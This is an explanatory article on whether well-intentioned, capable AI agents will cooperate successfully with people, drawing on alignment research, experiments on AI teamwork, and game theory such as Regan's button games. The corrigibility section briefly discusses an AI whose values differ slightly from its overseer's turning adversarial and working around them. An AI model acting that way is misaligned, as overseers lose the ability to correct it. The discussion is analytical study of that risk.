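# Whether capable AI agents with aligned intentions will cooperate successfully with people

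## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Human–AI cooperation is joint work between people and AI systems towards aims that they share, or that at least do not conflict. Researchers study it in AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend), game theory, psychology and the philosophy of action. They disagree about where the ability to cooperate comes from. Some alignment researchers expect that an AI agent that plans well and is trying to do what people want will also work well with people, because doing so helps it reach its goal. Others regard cooperation as a separate ability. For example, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises work on "Cooperative AI" as calling for understanding, communication, commitment and shared norms. A third view, described in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026),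 is that cooperation belongs to the whole system of people and machines, and depends on what they expect of one another, the norms and incentives they work under, and how their organisations are set up.

All of this assumes that the agent has good intentions. An agent working against a person will clearly be a bad partner, so the disagreement is about agents that are on the person's side.

### A shared analysis that goes wrong

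Suppose an AI agent and a researcher have until evening to work out from a table of archaeological sites whether larger settlements had richer graves. The researcher writes in the chat that only the later sites matter, meaning those from after iron tools reached the region. The agent takes "later" to mean the more recent half of the sites in the table, filters the rows, computes a correlation and writes up the conclusion. The researcher sees the new paragraph, assumes the agent understood her remark, and goes back to the introduction. The agent wanted a correct answer, as she did, and made no arithmetic mistakes, but its answer is wrong because it used a different set of sites from the one she meant.

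Kotalwar, Das and Rosé recorded something close to this in simulation in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). They gave 38 archaeology tasks from a data-analysis benchmark to an AI agent, which worked either alone or with one or two colleagues in a shared workspace. The language model DeepSeek V3.2 played both the agent and its colleagues, and only their written guidance differed. A "data specialist" attended to variables and computation, and a "researcher" to the meaning of the question and the strength of the evidence. In one session a colleague suggested a time criterion, the agent misapplied it, nobody checked the edit, and an unsupported claim went into the team's hypothesis. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent averaged 0.71 alone, 0.69 with the data specialist, 0.68 with the researcher and 0.63 with both.

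The averages have standard errors of roughly 0.05, so the small drops with one colleague may be noise. The drop with two is harder to dismiss, because the three-member score rose by 0.13 when the team began by writing down who knew what and who had to approve which step, even though the same model still played every member. No people took part, so the results are limited evidence about how people would do. However, a person would resemble the agent far less than these colleagues did.

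Honest agents can also fail because they lack a good way to communicate. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had AI agents arrange a staff meeting, each agent holding the calendar of one professor or teaching assistant. A single agent with all the calendars could have solved the problem. Every run failed when Claude Opus 4.8 acted for the professor, GPT-5.4 acted for three or more assistants, and each assistant had a separate conversation with the professor's agent. The agents either kept exchanging messages without settling on a time or booked different times with different assistants. The professor's agent could not combine replies from separate conversations. Once it could, nine runs in ten succeeded, even with seven assistants. These agents served different people whose wishes might compete, so this is not a pure case of shared aims.

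### Planning alone and planning with a partner

The expectation that skill carries over is about *consequentialist agents*, which choose actions by predicting their results and ranking those results by their goals. (The term describes how an agent chooses, and does not commit it to the moral theory of the same name.) Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a chess program that searches far ahead and chooses moves by their expected results. Because predictions are uncertain, such an agent also needs a utility, a number for how good each outcome is. A ranking alone would not let it weigh a probable small gain against an improbable large one.

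*Planning competence* is skill at finding actions that achieve a given goal, across many kinds of situation. The chess program has this skill only on the board. Arbital's example of the broad kind is a plan that crosses domains. An agent makes a chess move to win a game, wins the game to win a tournament, and uses the prize money to rent a car to drive to the supermarket for milk.

When someone else's choices affect the result, the agent has to predict those as well. Its *partner model* is its set of beliefs about what the person will do, knows, wants and can follow. In the archaeology case, it included the false belief that by "later" the researcher meant the younger half of the table. A *best response* is the action with the best expected result, given what the agent expects its partner to do. Suppose an agent and a researcher need to clean the data and write the introduction. Either can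 do either job, but they finish on time only if they take different ones. If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the researcher will clean the data, its best response is to write, because writing then succeeds with probability 0.7 and cleaning with probability 0.3. If she writes too, the data don't get cleaned, even though the agent's reasoning was sound.

An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Both ways of splitting the two jobs are equilibria. A *convention* is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and people follow it because they expect others to. For example, everyone in a laboratory might expect the newcomer to clean the data. *Self-play* is training in which an agent practises with copies of itself. An agent that learned joint analysis this way would have worked only with partners that interpret "later" as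 it does.

### Trying to help and managing to help

The good intentions in the question have a standard definition. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI *A* aligned with an operator *H* when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano more specifically called this property *intent alignment*. An agent's *principal* is the person or group it acts for, here the researcher.

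Christiano explains the idea with a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant is aligned, but can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or know H too little to see that a side effect is bad. In his example, the assistant goes to the store for apples, believing that H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano uses "what H wants" to describe the assistant's own aim, which is to do whatever H wants. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On that reading, the trip for apples is aligned behaviour, and so is the archaeology agent's faulty filter. If the phrase instead referred to the particular thing H prefers, the assistant would not be trying to do what H wants, because it is not trying to get oranges.

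The definition thus separates motivation from competence, what an AI is trying to do from how well it does it. More knowledge makes a better assistant, in Christiano's account, but not a more aligned one. Asking questions involves both. An aligned assistant will weigh how much the choice of fruit matters to H, how sure it already is and how annoying the question would be, and it can get that wrong too, for instance by keeping quiet when H would have welcomed the interruption. (Assistance games, formal models in which a person and an AI share one goal that only the person knows at the start, treat this choice mathematically.)

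Christiano calls his definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and even harder to specify what a person wants. The line between motivation and competence is also unclear. An agent that misunderstands its principal badly enough will pursue something the principal does not want, and the definition gives no way to tell when an honest mistake becomes a different goal.

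If an aligned agent fails to work well with a person, the cause lies in what the agent knows or can do, in the person, or in the arrangement between them. The disagreement is therefore largely about competence, and about whether general skill at planning brings the particular skills needed to work with people.

### What counts as successful cooperation

*Cooperation* means acting together so that all parties achieve their shared or compatible aims better than they would separately. Judging its success therefore requires comparing *solo skill*, how well an agent does a task alone, with *joint skill*, how well it does the task with a partner. A person working with an AI shows *augmentation* if the pair outperforms the person alone, and *synergy* if it outperforms the better of the two alone. The simulated archaeology teams in their ordinary form showed no synergy, since the agent scored higher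 by itself. Whether they showed augmentation is unknown, because Kotalwar et al. did not test the simulated colleagues without the agent.

A good result can also come about by luck, or because one party did everything, so a definition of cooperation has to cover how the parties work. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (Bratman, 1999; first published in 1992), which sets three conditions. The first is *mutual responsiveness*, as when each singer in a duet tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is doing the same. The second is *commitment to the joint activity*, meaning that each intends that they do the thing together and keeps at it. The third is *commitment to mutual support*, a readiness to help the other with the other's part. Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*,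 applies these conditions to two people meeting for lunch. They have to coordinate when and where to meet, whoever knows the restaurant should help the other find it, and neither may simply leave on spotting better company. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, points out that Bratman requires only a commitment to help in at least one relevant circumstance.

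Bratman also requires the parties to intend that their detailed plans fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates this with two people who both intend to paint a house, but one intends to paint it all green and the other all purple. The researcher and her agent are in a similar position, but neither knows that their plans conflict.

It is doubtful whether a machine can meet conditions about intentions. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that AI agents mimic responsiveness and persistence and so create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* counts as cooperation any actions that support joint outcomes, whatever the motive, but this definition would include lucky accidents. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) grants that different psychological mechanisms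 may play the role that intentions play in his model. One can therefore ask whether an agent adjusts, persists and helps, including when circumstances change, without settling what goes on inside it. On this definition, a person and an AI agent cooperate successfully if they adjust to each other, keep to the joint task and help each other with it, and if the outcome serves their aims better than separate work would have.

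Finishing the task is not enough for successful cooperation. *RealCLI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that work through a computer's command line, found that 91.0% of successful runs with a user still failed at least one check on collaboration, such as those on authorisation, handling conflicts and warning about risks. Because a single failed check counts, this figure measures how common lapses are but gives little indication of how serious they are. Communicating well is not enough either. In 53.3% of the cases where the finished work broke a constraint the user had stated and communication checks applied, the agent had passed all of those checks, meaning that it responded properly to the constraint but then didn't keep to it.

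Obedience falls short of cooperation because only the agent adjusts. If a researcher tells an agent to drop every site before a given date, but the file shows that she has misread the date column, an obedient agent drops the sites anyway, while a cooperative agent tells her about the mistake. An agent also isn't cooperating if it achieves her goal by bypassing her. In a 2022 lecture, Bratman rules out calling a trip to Boston joint if one traveller has thrown the other into the trunk of the car, since each must intend the trip to happen partly through the other's intention.

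People can help someone unasked without being in a joint activity with them. Salice and Satne (2020), in *Helping Others in Interaction*, define help as contributing to another person's goal while predicting that the person will benefit, which covers lifting a stranger's pram onto a bus. But within a joint activity, help can follow from planning alone. In their example, two philosophers, Alba and Simon, are writing a paper together, and Simon gets stuck on his part. Alba helps because she intends to write the paper with him, and they can't finish it without that part. She doesn't need a separate desire to help Simon.

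People can also coordinate without acting together. Pedestrians on a crowded sidewalk constantly adjust to one another to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together, an example Bratman takes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. He adds that there may well be creatures that plan as individuals and are good at strategic interaction but lack the capacity for shared intentions. His main thesis leans against treating cooperation as a separate ability, even though this possibility seems to support that view. He argues that if good individual planners have intentions about what *we* do, and those intentions interlock and are out in the open, then acting together follows from the ordinary demand that means fit ends. On his account, planning is the core of cooperation and little else is needed, though planning skill alone does not supply the rest.

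### Three readings of "generalise"

The claim that planning skill generalises to cooperation may be about first meetings. Coordinating with a partner one has never trained or practised with is called *zero-shot coordination*. With no history to go on, the archaeology agent would have to notice that "later" was ambiguous or guess the sense a specialist would give it.

A weaker claim is that the agent works well after some experience with the person. An agent can do badly on the first afternoon and still meet this standard if it learns from the experience. The important questions are how fast it learns, how much harm its mistakes do in the meantime, and how much of the adjusting the researcher has to do. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI in robots, recommends that evaluations report earlier joint training and the extra coordination that a new pairing needs, identify gains that come from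 changes in people's behaviour, and distinguish the team's competence from the robot's. If a test leaves these out, readers can mistake the results of a team's practice together for an agent's ability to work with someone new.

The claim may also be about the limit of very high capability. No experiment on existing systems tests this version directly, so a current model's failure does not refute it. Experimental results bear on it only through trends, such as whether joint skill rises with solo skill or lags behind.

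Very high capability would also affect how well a person can predict the agent's actions. Arbital observes that someone facing a far stronger chess player can be surer of the final result than of any particular move. That hardly matters to an opponent, but it matters to a partner, who has to act on the next move. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) lists mutual predictability among the marks of a successful team, along with common ground (what the members mutually know and assume) and the ability to direct one another. An agent could therefore model the researcher perfectly and still be hard for her to work with. Such a strong planner might foresee this difficulty and choose moves she can follow, as people who expect skill to carry over to cooperation assume.

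## The argument that planning skill carries over to working with people

A person is part of the world in which an agent plans. If the researcher's next move affects whether the archaeology question gets a correct answer, an agent that plans well has as much reason to think about her as about the columns of the table. The argument that planning skill carries over to cooperation builds on this thought and needs four premises:

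1. *Shared aim.* The agent wants what the person wants, so it wants their joint work to succeed.
2. *Useful means.* Predicting the person, asking, explaining, giving way and keeping one's word all help the joint work to succeed.
3. *Transfer.* An agent that finds good means in other domains will find these too, and will learn what it needs to know about its partner.
4. *Sufficiency.* An agent that takes the best action given its beliefs about its partner thereby cooperates successfully.

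The argument concludes that an intent-aligned agent that is highly competent at planning will cooperate successfully with people. It is a reconstruction from individual premises that alignment researchers have defended or relied on, usually while discussing something else.

### The aim, and the means to it

Intent alignment nearly guarantees Shared aim. An agent that is trying to do whatever the researcher wants will want the analysis to succeed if she does. It will also care how they get there to the extent that she does. For instance, if she wants to understand the analysis well enough to defend it, the agent will want that too.

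Christiano relied on this argument in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. A *corrigible* agent, in his broad sense, helps people find and correct mistakes in it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He considers an agent that serves its overseer's short-term preferences, including preferences about the agent's own conduct. Such an agent switches off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to.

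He is less confident about an agent that shares a person's long-term values and is corrigible only because this serves those values. He argues that if their values differed even slightly, the agent and the person would become adversaries and the corrigibility would break down. He has the same worry about assistance games, because the agent's method of inferring values will probably give slightly different results from the person's own reflection. An honest mistake about the researcher's ultimate aims could therefore lead an agent to work around her. A shared aim is safer if "what she wants" includes how she wants the agent to treat her.

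Asking, explaining, giving way and keeping its word can all help an agent reach its goal. The agent that was 70% sure the researcher would clean the data could have asked her before it started writing. Asking would have raised the pair's chance of success from 70% to 100%, so it was worthwhile as long as its drawbacks amounted to less than 30% of the value of finishing. Explaining what it is doing lets her plan around it. Giving way when she has already started a job avoids duplicate work, and keeping its word lets her rely on it the next time.

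The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has argued that an agent trying to help a person will, to do so, form beliefs about what the person cares about and gather information to improve those beliefs. He hopes intent alignment can produce the good behaviour found in assistance games without their modelling assumptions, such as a fixed measure of how good each outcome is for the person.

Christiano also relied on Useful means and Transfer in a disagreement with the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Critch had imagined an economy in which companies hand their management to AI systems, and competition to increase output crowds out human needs over time. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to its board and enlist people's help in avoiding an outcome nobody wanted. Critch replied that the boards would already have told their systems to move too fast for such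 conversations, because rival boards were doing the same. He attributed the obstacle to competition between principals, not to poor planning by the AI systems.

### Finding the means and learning about the partner

The argument depends mostly on the premise that skill at chess or programming transfers to working with people. The best case for this premise is that predicting people is a prediction problem like any other. Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that an agent doesn't need a very accurate model of someone's preferences to predict that they want the off button to work, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He thinks judging whether a plan would mislead somebody is easier than devising a deceptive plan. Agents should therefore fail to predict their overseers less often as they become smarter.

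He adds that an agent with only an approximate idea of what its overseer wants can still tell that the overseer would like that idea to be more accurate. So the agent has a reason to learn more, and to build successors that know more. This supports the second half of Transfer, that the agent learns what it needs.

Christiano's examples are preferences that nearly everyone has, such as not wanting to be lied to. But only people who know the researcher's subject or have followed her conversation would know what she means by "the later sites." Christiano also sets aside how reliable the agent's predictions are in situations unlike its training, which may include working with a new partner who works in an unfamiliar way.

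In 2019 a commenter put a bolder version of Transfer to Shah, who had recently worked on experiments in which agents trained by self-play did poorly with people in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. The commenter suggested that a strong enough learner might not need to study people in advance, because it could adapt to whomever it met, making only a small, finite number of mistakes compared with the best hypothesis available to it.

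A simple version of the mathematics shows why this is plausible. Suppose the learner has a list of possible rules for its partner's behaviour, each of which gives a yes-or-no forecast, and divides a total weight of 1 among them. It makes the forecast backed by most of the remaining weight, then strikes out every rule that was wrong, so each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the true rule is on the list with starting weight *w*, the learner never strikes it out, so after *m* mistakes *w* ≤ 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, and therefore *m* ≤ log<sub>2</sub>(1/*w*). A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, roughly 2<sup>−*K*</sup> for a rule that takes *K* bits to write down. The learner then makes at most about *K* mistakes with any partner whose rule is on the list and takes *K* bits to write down.

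Shah doubted that the number of mistakes would be small, and he did not expect AI systems to be powerful enough to use a simplicity prior. A person's behaviour takes many bits to describe. Prior knowledge of people helps, since a learner that starts by giving this researcher's rule a weight of 2<sup>−20</sup> will make at most 20 mistakes. The bound also counts all mistakes equally, however serious they are, and assumes that the partner's rule stays fixed.

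Shah's main objection was that the wider the range of partners an agent has to be ready for, the less well it can coordinate with any of them. Two people who must say the same word, "heads" or "tails", can probably manage it, but nobody could do so with an arbitrary agent. The commenter worried that an agent that learned about people only on the job might not distinguish them from their surroundings, and might conclude, for example, that having wifi and moving on wheels at 150 kilometres an hour are human traits.

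Shah nonetheless agreed that AI systems will probably, eventually, work well with whatever is in their environment. He expected that by then they would have a good concept of "human", because humans are a natural category. He thus rejected Transfer for near-term systems but accepted something like it for later ones. In the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of alignment research, he later suggested that instead of training agents together, developers might do better to pretrain a large language model and then use human judgements to fine-tune it to be cooperative. If so, a good partner may need particular training data as well as general skill.

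### From the best action to successful cooperation

The case for Sufficiency is that the agent's options already include everything it could do to improve cooperation. It can ask, wait, explain or choose a plan that is easy to follow. If one of these would have given a better expected result than what the agent did, the agent did not take the best action. A failure must therefore come from its beliefs or from something outside its control.

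In favourable cases, an agent can cooperate successfully if it can predict what its partner will do. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-player game that shows this. Each player chooses C or D, and each cell lists the agent's payoff and then its partner's.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Agent plays D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

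The partner does better with C whatever the agent does. An agent that works this out will play C, and both will get 1, which is the best outcome for each and the only equilibrium. If the agent instead thinks its partner will play C with probability *p*, C gives it 1.1*p* − 0.1 on average and D gives it 1 − *p*, so C is better once *p* exceeds about 0.52. The agent therefore needs only a reasonably accurate model of its partner to cooperate, without a separate disposition to do so.

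Some joint tasks lack this structure. If the agent and the researcher divide the cleaning and the writing without talking, the agent can take the best action available and the data may still be dirty. Sufficiency is true if "successfully" means "as well as anyone could with those beliefs and options", but people who ask whether AI agents will cooperate successfully usually want to know whether the work will get done.

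### What follows on each reading

For first meetings, the argument needs a strong form of Transfer. The agent must arrive with a good enough model of people, or must notice what it doesn't know and be able to find out before it does damage. The mistake bound helps little here, because a single mistake can spoil a first meeting. If the premises hold only in their weaker forms, it follows only that the agent will make sensible choices under uncertainty, and the researcher may still feel that the afternoon was wasted.

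The argument is stronger when the agent and the person have time to get used to each other. This holds only if the agent can learn from its early mistakes, those mistakes do tolerable harm, and the researcher doesn't change her habits faster than the agent learns them. The argument then supports the conclusion that cooperation will improve with experience, at a speed that depends on how much the agent knew about people to begin with.

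Transfer is most plausible for extremely capable agents, and Shah's concession applies to them. An agent that good at prediction would know what "later" meant, or know that it should ask. The weak point is then Sufficiency, because no amount of planning skill in the agent guarantees that the person will understand it, trust it or respond to it.

### Cooperation as something to build separately

The computer scientist Barbara Grosz argued in her 1994 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, published in 1996, that designers must build collaboration into a system from the start and can't expect it as a by-product or patch it on later. Partners usually have different and incomplete knowledge, she said, so a collaborative system has to guess at their beliefs and intentions and be ready to withdraw its guesses. It can't make a complete plan and then carry it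 out, because the partners' plan changes as they act. In one of her examples, a user asks a system to test the connection between two computers. The system finds one of them down, restarts it and then runs the test, because it is working towards the user's goal and not just following the command.

Her examples show what a collaborator needs, but they don't show that designers must build it in from the start. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Barbara J. Grosz's Collaborative Systems*, noted that the address does not clearly support this claim. A defender of Transfer could also accept her whole list, because any good planner revises its beliefs and replans as it acts in a changing world, and a partner is one source of change. Grosz's claim was more convincing when planning programs worked from fixed descriptions of their surroundings than it is for systems that learn from human conversation.

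She also pointed to ants, which recruit nestmates to help carry food too large for one of them. Drawing on the biologist E. O. Wilson, she noted that a social insect's behaviour is no more ingenious than a solitary insect's, and that the colony's achievements come from combining simple behaviours through communication. Cooperation can thus exist without much planning skill, which suggests that the two are separable. This doesn't refute the argument, which is only that planning skill is enough when the aims are shared.

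Dafoe and colleagues argue that cooperation should be its own research field. They hold that it takes distinct kinds of social intelligence, which they group under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They note that many of AI's famous successes came in two-player zero-sum games such as chess, Go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game an agent can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent, so it can play well without knowing who its opponent is. These games also give players no opportunity to learn to cooperate. By a rough keyword count, machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research.

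This is a good reason to doubt that skill gained in competitive games will transfer. It applies less to agents that learned from large amounts of human text, which includes many examples of people working together. Dafoe and colleagues also mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, including ones who inched forward at intersections.

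Much of their agenda lies outside the question of well-meaning agents. They take agents' preferences as given and concentrate on what they call "horizontal" problems, in which several principals all count. They consider purely common interests, which a person and their AI have when alignment succeeds, an edge case among cooperation problems. Trust, deception and broken promises matter mainly where interests partly conflict, but understanding and communication matter even when interests are fully shared, so Transfer has to supply those two abilities.

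In a more recent study, *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models small mazes to solve, alone and in pairs. In a pair, two copies of the same model each saw a map with about half the cells hidden, and they had to agree on every move. To separate the difficulty of cooperating from the difficulty of combining two maps, the experimenters also gave a single model both partial maps. Nearly every model did reliably worse in a pair than alone. In one failure, one copy of Grok-3 gave coordinates as row then column, and the other read them as column then row. Davidson and colleagues conclude that collaboration is a separate capability that current training does not develop well enough.

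The same results offer Transfer some support. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering tended to do better in pairs, with exceptions. OpenAI's o3, a strong model, found some useful ways to coordinate without being prompted. It opened by fixing a coordinate scheme, stating where it thought the start was and asking for the missing cells. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols meant. The experiment paired models from 2025 with copies of themselves. Their skill alone did not make them equally skilled in pairs, but the experiment did not test how they would have done with people.

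### When a well-meaning agent lacks the skill

The argument assumes that developers can give an AI good intentions and general competence separately. Shah has defended dividing the alignment problem this way, starting with motivation. He argues that an AI trying to do what people want will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause a catastrophe, and that a well-motivated system should easily realise that it ought to help people understand their own values.

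Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, replied that the realising may be easy but the helping is much harder. He argued in exchanges with Shah and Christiano that some problems of competence are as urgent as problems of motivation. An AI with good intentions might give people power faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or offer them options as irresistible as an addictive game. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. This last case poses a difficulty for *Useful means*, because explaining helps only if the agent's ability to persuade does not exceed its understanding.

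Dai also doubted that motivation and competence separate cleanly. Suppose developers built a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help. They would have solved the motivation problem but would have no obvious way to make the imitation more competent. If they gave it a superintelligent question-answering system, it might carelessly ask something dangerous. Shah called that a failure of competence, but Dai thought it was also a failure of motivation, because the combined system would no longer be trying to do what the person wants.

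Christiano agreed that a definition of alignment shouldn't settle which problems deserve attention. He still judged work on the corruption of human values to be roughly a tenth as valuable as work on motivation, while Dai thought the two risks were comparable. Their disagreement about priorities doesn't affect Dai's narrower point that sincerely wanting to help doesn't make an agent able to help. Transfer therefore needs independent support.

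Other objections apply to different premises. Two count against Sufficiency. If there are several equally good ways to divide the work, two well-meaning partners can each choose sensibly and still clash, and a person who misunderstands the agent, or trusts it too much or too little, can undo its best action. Agents that trained only with copies of themselves have done poorly with people, which counts against Transfer, as does any lag of language models' joint skill behind their solo skill. People also change their behaviour in response to the agent, which makes its model of them out of date and so weakens the case for Transfer. Asking, deferring and acting alone can each do harm at the wrong moment, and the difficulty of judging when to do which complicates Useful means. Where the work involves people with other aims, Shared aim does not cover everyone whose cooperation the agent needs.

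## Why shared aims do not settle who does what

Sufficiency, the last of the four premises, holds that an agent cooperates successfully if it takes the best action given its beliefs about its partner. A fair test is a case where both parties want exactly the same thing, know the whole situation and reason without mistakes, so that little else can go wrong. Moral philosophers studied such cases decades before AI researchers did, because they were interested in act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. Two people who follow this theory share the aim of making the overall outcome as good as possible.

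### Two buttons

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan imagined two such agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button and must decide whether to push it, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of each outcome, and both agents want the highest value possible.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
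| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Since Poof isn't pushing, Whiff would turn a 6 into a 0 by pushing, so not pushing is his best response. The same goes for Poof. Each has made the best choice given what the other did, but together they have missed the 10. Their beliefs may also have been true, since each may have correctly expected the other not to push. The defence of Sufficiency was that a failure must come from the agent's beliefs or from something outside its control. When both expectations are correct, Whiff's beliefs are true, and the only thing outside his control is Poof's choice, which was as sensible as his own.

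Both pushing is an equilibrium too. Regan argued that when agents share one goal, the best combination of choices is always an equilibrium. If one agent could improve on it by changing only his own choice, it wouldn't be the best. So good individual reasoning always permits the best outcome, but it may also permit worse ones.

Regan's test concerns what the other agent actually does. Sobel (2010) notes in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* that Regan dealt only with "fully objective" theories, in which a person's obligations don't depend on possibly mistaken beliefs. A real agent has to act on what it expects. If Whiff thinks Poof will push with probability *p*, pushing is worth 10*p* on average and not pushing is worth 6(1 − *p*). Pushing is at least as good when 16*p* ≥ 6, or *p* ≥ 0.375.

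An agent that puts the chance at 40% should therefore push, and one that puts it at 30% should not, even if they want the same thing and reason equally well. If these two agents meet, one pushes, the other doesn't, and they get 0. The right choice depends entirely on the agent's model of its partner. That model also has to include the partner's model of the agent, since Poof's choice depends on what he expects of Whiff.

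### Trying to reason to the best outcome

It seems obvious that both should push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational players who are on the same side, and know it, will choose as if they had planned together. Regan agreed that pushing was the obvious thing to do, but denied that act-utilitarianism made it obvious. Under that theory, Whiff should do whatever works best given what Poof does, so if Poof doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't either.

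An agent that knows nothing about its partner might treat both choices as equally likely. That works in this game, because each agent then expects 5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so both push. But Regan showed that this depends on the particular payoffs. Suppose the outcome is worth 5 when Whiff alone pushes, with the other payoffs unchanged. At even odds, Whiff expects 7.5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so he pushes. Poof expects 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing, so he doesn't. They end up with 5, less than if neither had pushed.

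Appealing to symmetry does not solve the problem either. The argument is that Whiff and Poof are in the same position, so they should do the same thing, and the best thing for both to do is push. Regan replied with a game in which the outcome is worth 4 if exactly one of them pushes, 3 if both do and 0 if neither does. The best result now requires two identical agents to act differently, and symmetry gives them no way to decide which of them pushes. If each pushes at random with the same probability *q*, the average outcome is 8*q* − 5*q*<sup>2</sup>, which reaches its maximum of 3.2 when *q* is 0.8. Dividing the cleaning and the writing without talking is the same kind of problem.

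Whiff might also reason that Poof, being a perfect act-utilitarian, will respond correctly whatever Whiff does. On this reasoning, if Whiff pushes, Poof will push, so Whiff should push. Regan objected that this treats Whiff's choice as if it controlled Poof's, which the case rules out. If both reasoned this way, each choice would have to control the other.

People with good intentions must also be able to see that others share them. Regan discussed a society of 1,000 people under a dictator who will fall if at least 500 of them rebel at once. If fewer do, the rebellion fails and everyone who joined it dies. Suppose all 1,000 want to do whatever is best, but each believes the others are selfish and afraid. Then nobody can expect to do any good by rebelling, so nobody rebels.

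### Promises and telling the truth

Whiff and Poof could try talking to each other, but D. H. Hodgson argued in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that perfectly rational act-utilitarians would gain nothing from it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15 Singer, “Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?”* (2009) sets out his reasoning. A speaker who cares only about results tells the truth only when that has the best results, and telling the truth does good only if the listener is inclined to believe it. The listener will believe it only if she thinks the speaker has a reason to be truthful, but his only reason is that he expects her to believe him. So neither has grounds to form an expectation before the other does. The same problem applies to promises.

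David Lewis replied in a short note in 1972 that Hodgson had tacitly assumed his utilitarians could reason only from the facts in his description of them. Real utilitarians would know other things. They might know, for instance, that people in their society generally tell the truth. A utilitarian who knows this has good reason to believe what others say, and so good reason to be truthful himself.

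The philosopher Peter Singer tried to break the deadlock without outside facts. He argued that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many, so even a speaker with an even chance of being believed does better to tell the truth. The handout's objection is that some questions, such as whether there is a late train on Monday evenings, have only one false answer. Regan's more basic objection was that the listener might pay no attention at all. Mackie had imagined avoiding a collision on the pavement by calling out "Go to your left!" Regan said this works because people already use such sounds to communicate, and that if they didn't, the other pedestrian would have better reason to think Mackie was exercising his voice.

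Regan took a position between Hodgson and his critics. He thought act-utilitarians could make use of agreements, but that being act-utilitarians didn't guarantee it. Suppose Whiff and Poof agree to push. Whiff should keep the agreement if Poof keeps it and break it if Poof breaks it. An agreement helps only if it changes what they expect of each other, and whether it does depends on facts about them other than their goodwill and logic.

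An AI agent that works with people in English joins a practice in which people mostly mean what they say. That is the kind of extra fact Lewis had in mind, so Hodgson's deadlock is no great threat to ordinary conversation between the researcher and her agent. Promises are a harder case. Singer suggested that an act-utilitarian's promise could work as a sincere prediction that he will do the thing if it still seems best. According to the handout, this is probably less useful than an ordinary promise, because the listener can't plan around it as firmly. If the agent says it will clean the data by noon, the researcher needs to know whether it will drop the job when something slightly more valuable comes up. A good planner will count the damage to her trust, which is greater when they work together every day than when they meet once. But she would also have to know how much weight the agent gives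 that damage before she could rely on its word.

### How people settle such cases

People often coordinate without agreeing on anything. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they had not arranged a place. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. He also asked 42 people to name "heads" or "tails", telling them they would win if an unknown partner named the same one. Thirty-six said "heads". Two people drawn at random from the 42 would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if everyone chose at random. Schelling called such choices *focal points*, options that stand out to both parties and that each expects to stand out to the other. "Heads" has no advantage under the rules of the game, but it stands out because people are used to saying it first.

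In *Convention* (1969), Lewis argued that such solutions to recurring coordination problems last as conventions, which each person prefers to follow as long as the others do. His best-known example comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, the call stayed cut off. A convention grew up that the original caller rang back. The reverse would have worked just as well, so a newcomer could not have worked out the rule from the townspeople's aims and would have had to learn it from what they did.

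The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a different idea, *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks what *we* should do and then does his part, whereas an individual reasoner asks what *I* should do, given what I expect the other person to do. In the button game, the pair does best if both push, so each team reasoner pushes. Team reasoning explains why pushing seems obvious, which best-response reasoning alone doesn't.

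Regan had proposed something close to this. *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that his agents first identify who else is willing and able to cooperate, then do their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. If Poof has decided on other grounds not to push, Whiff finds that Poof is unavailable and doesn't push either.

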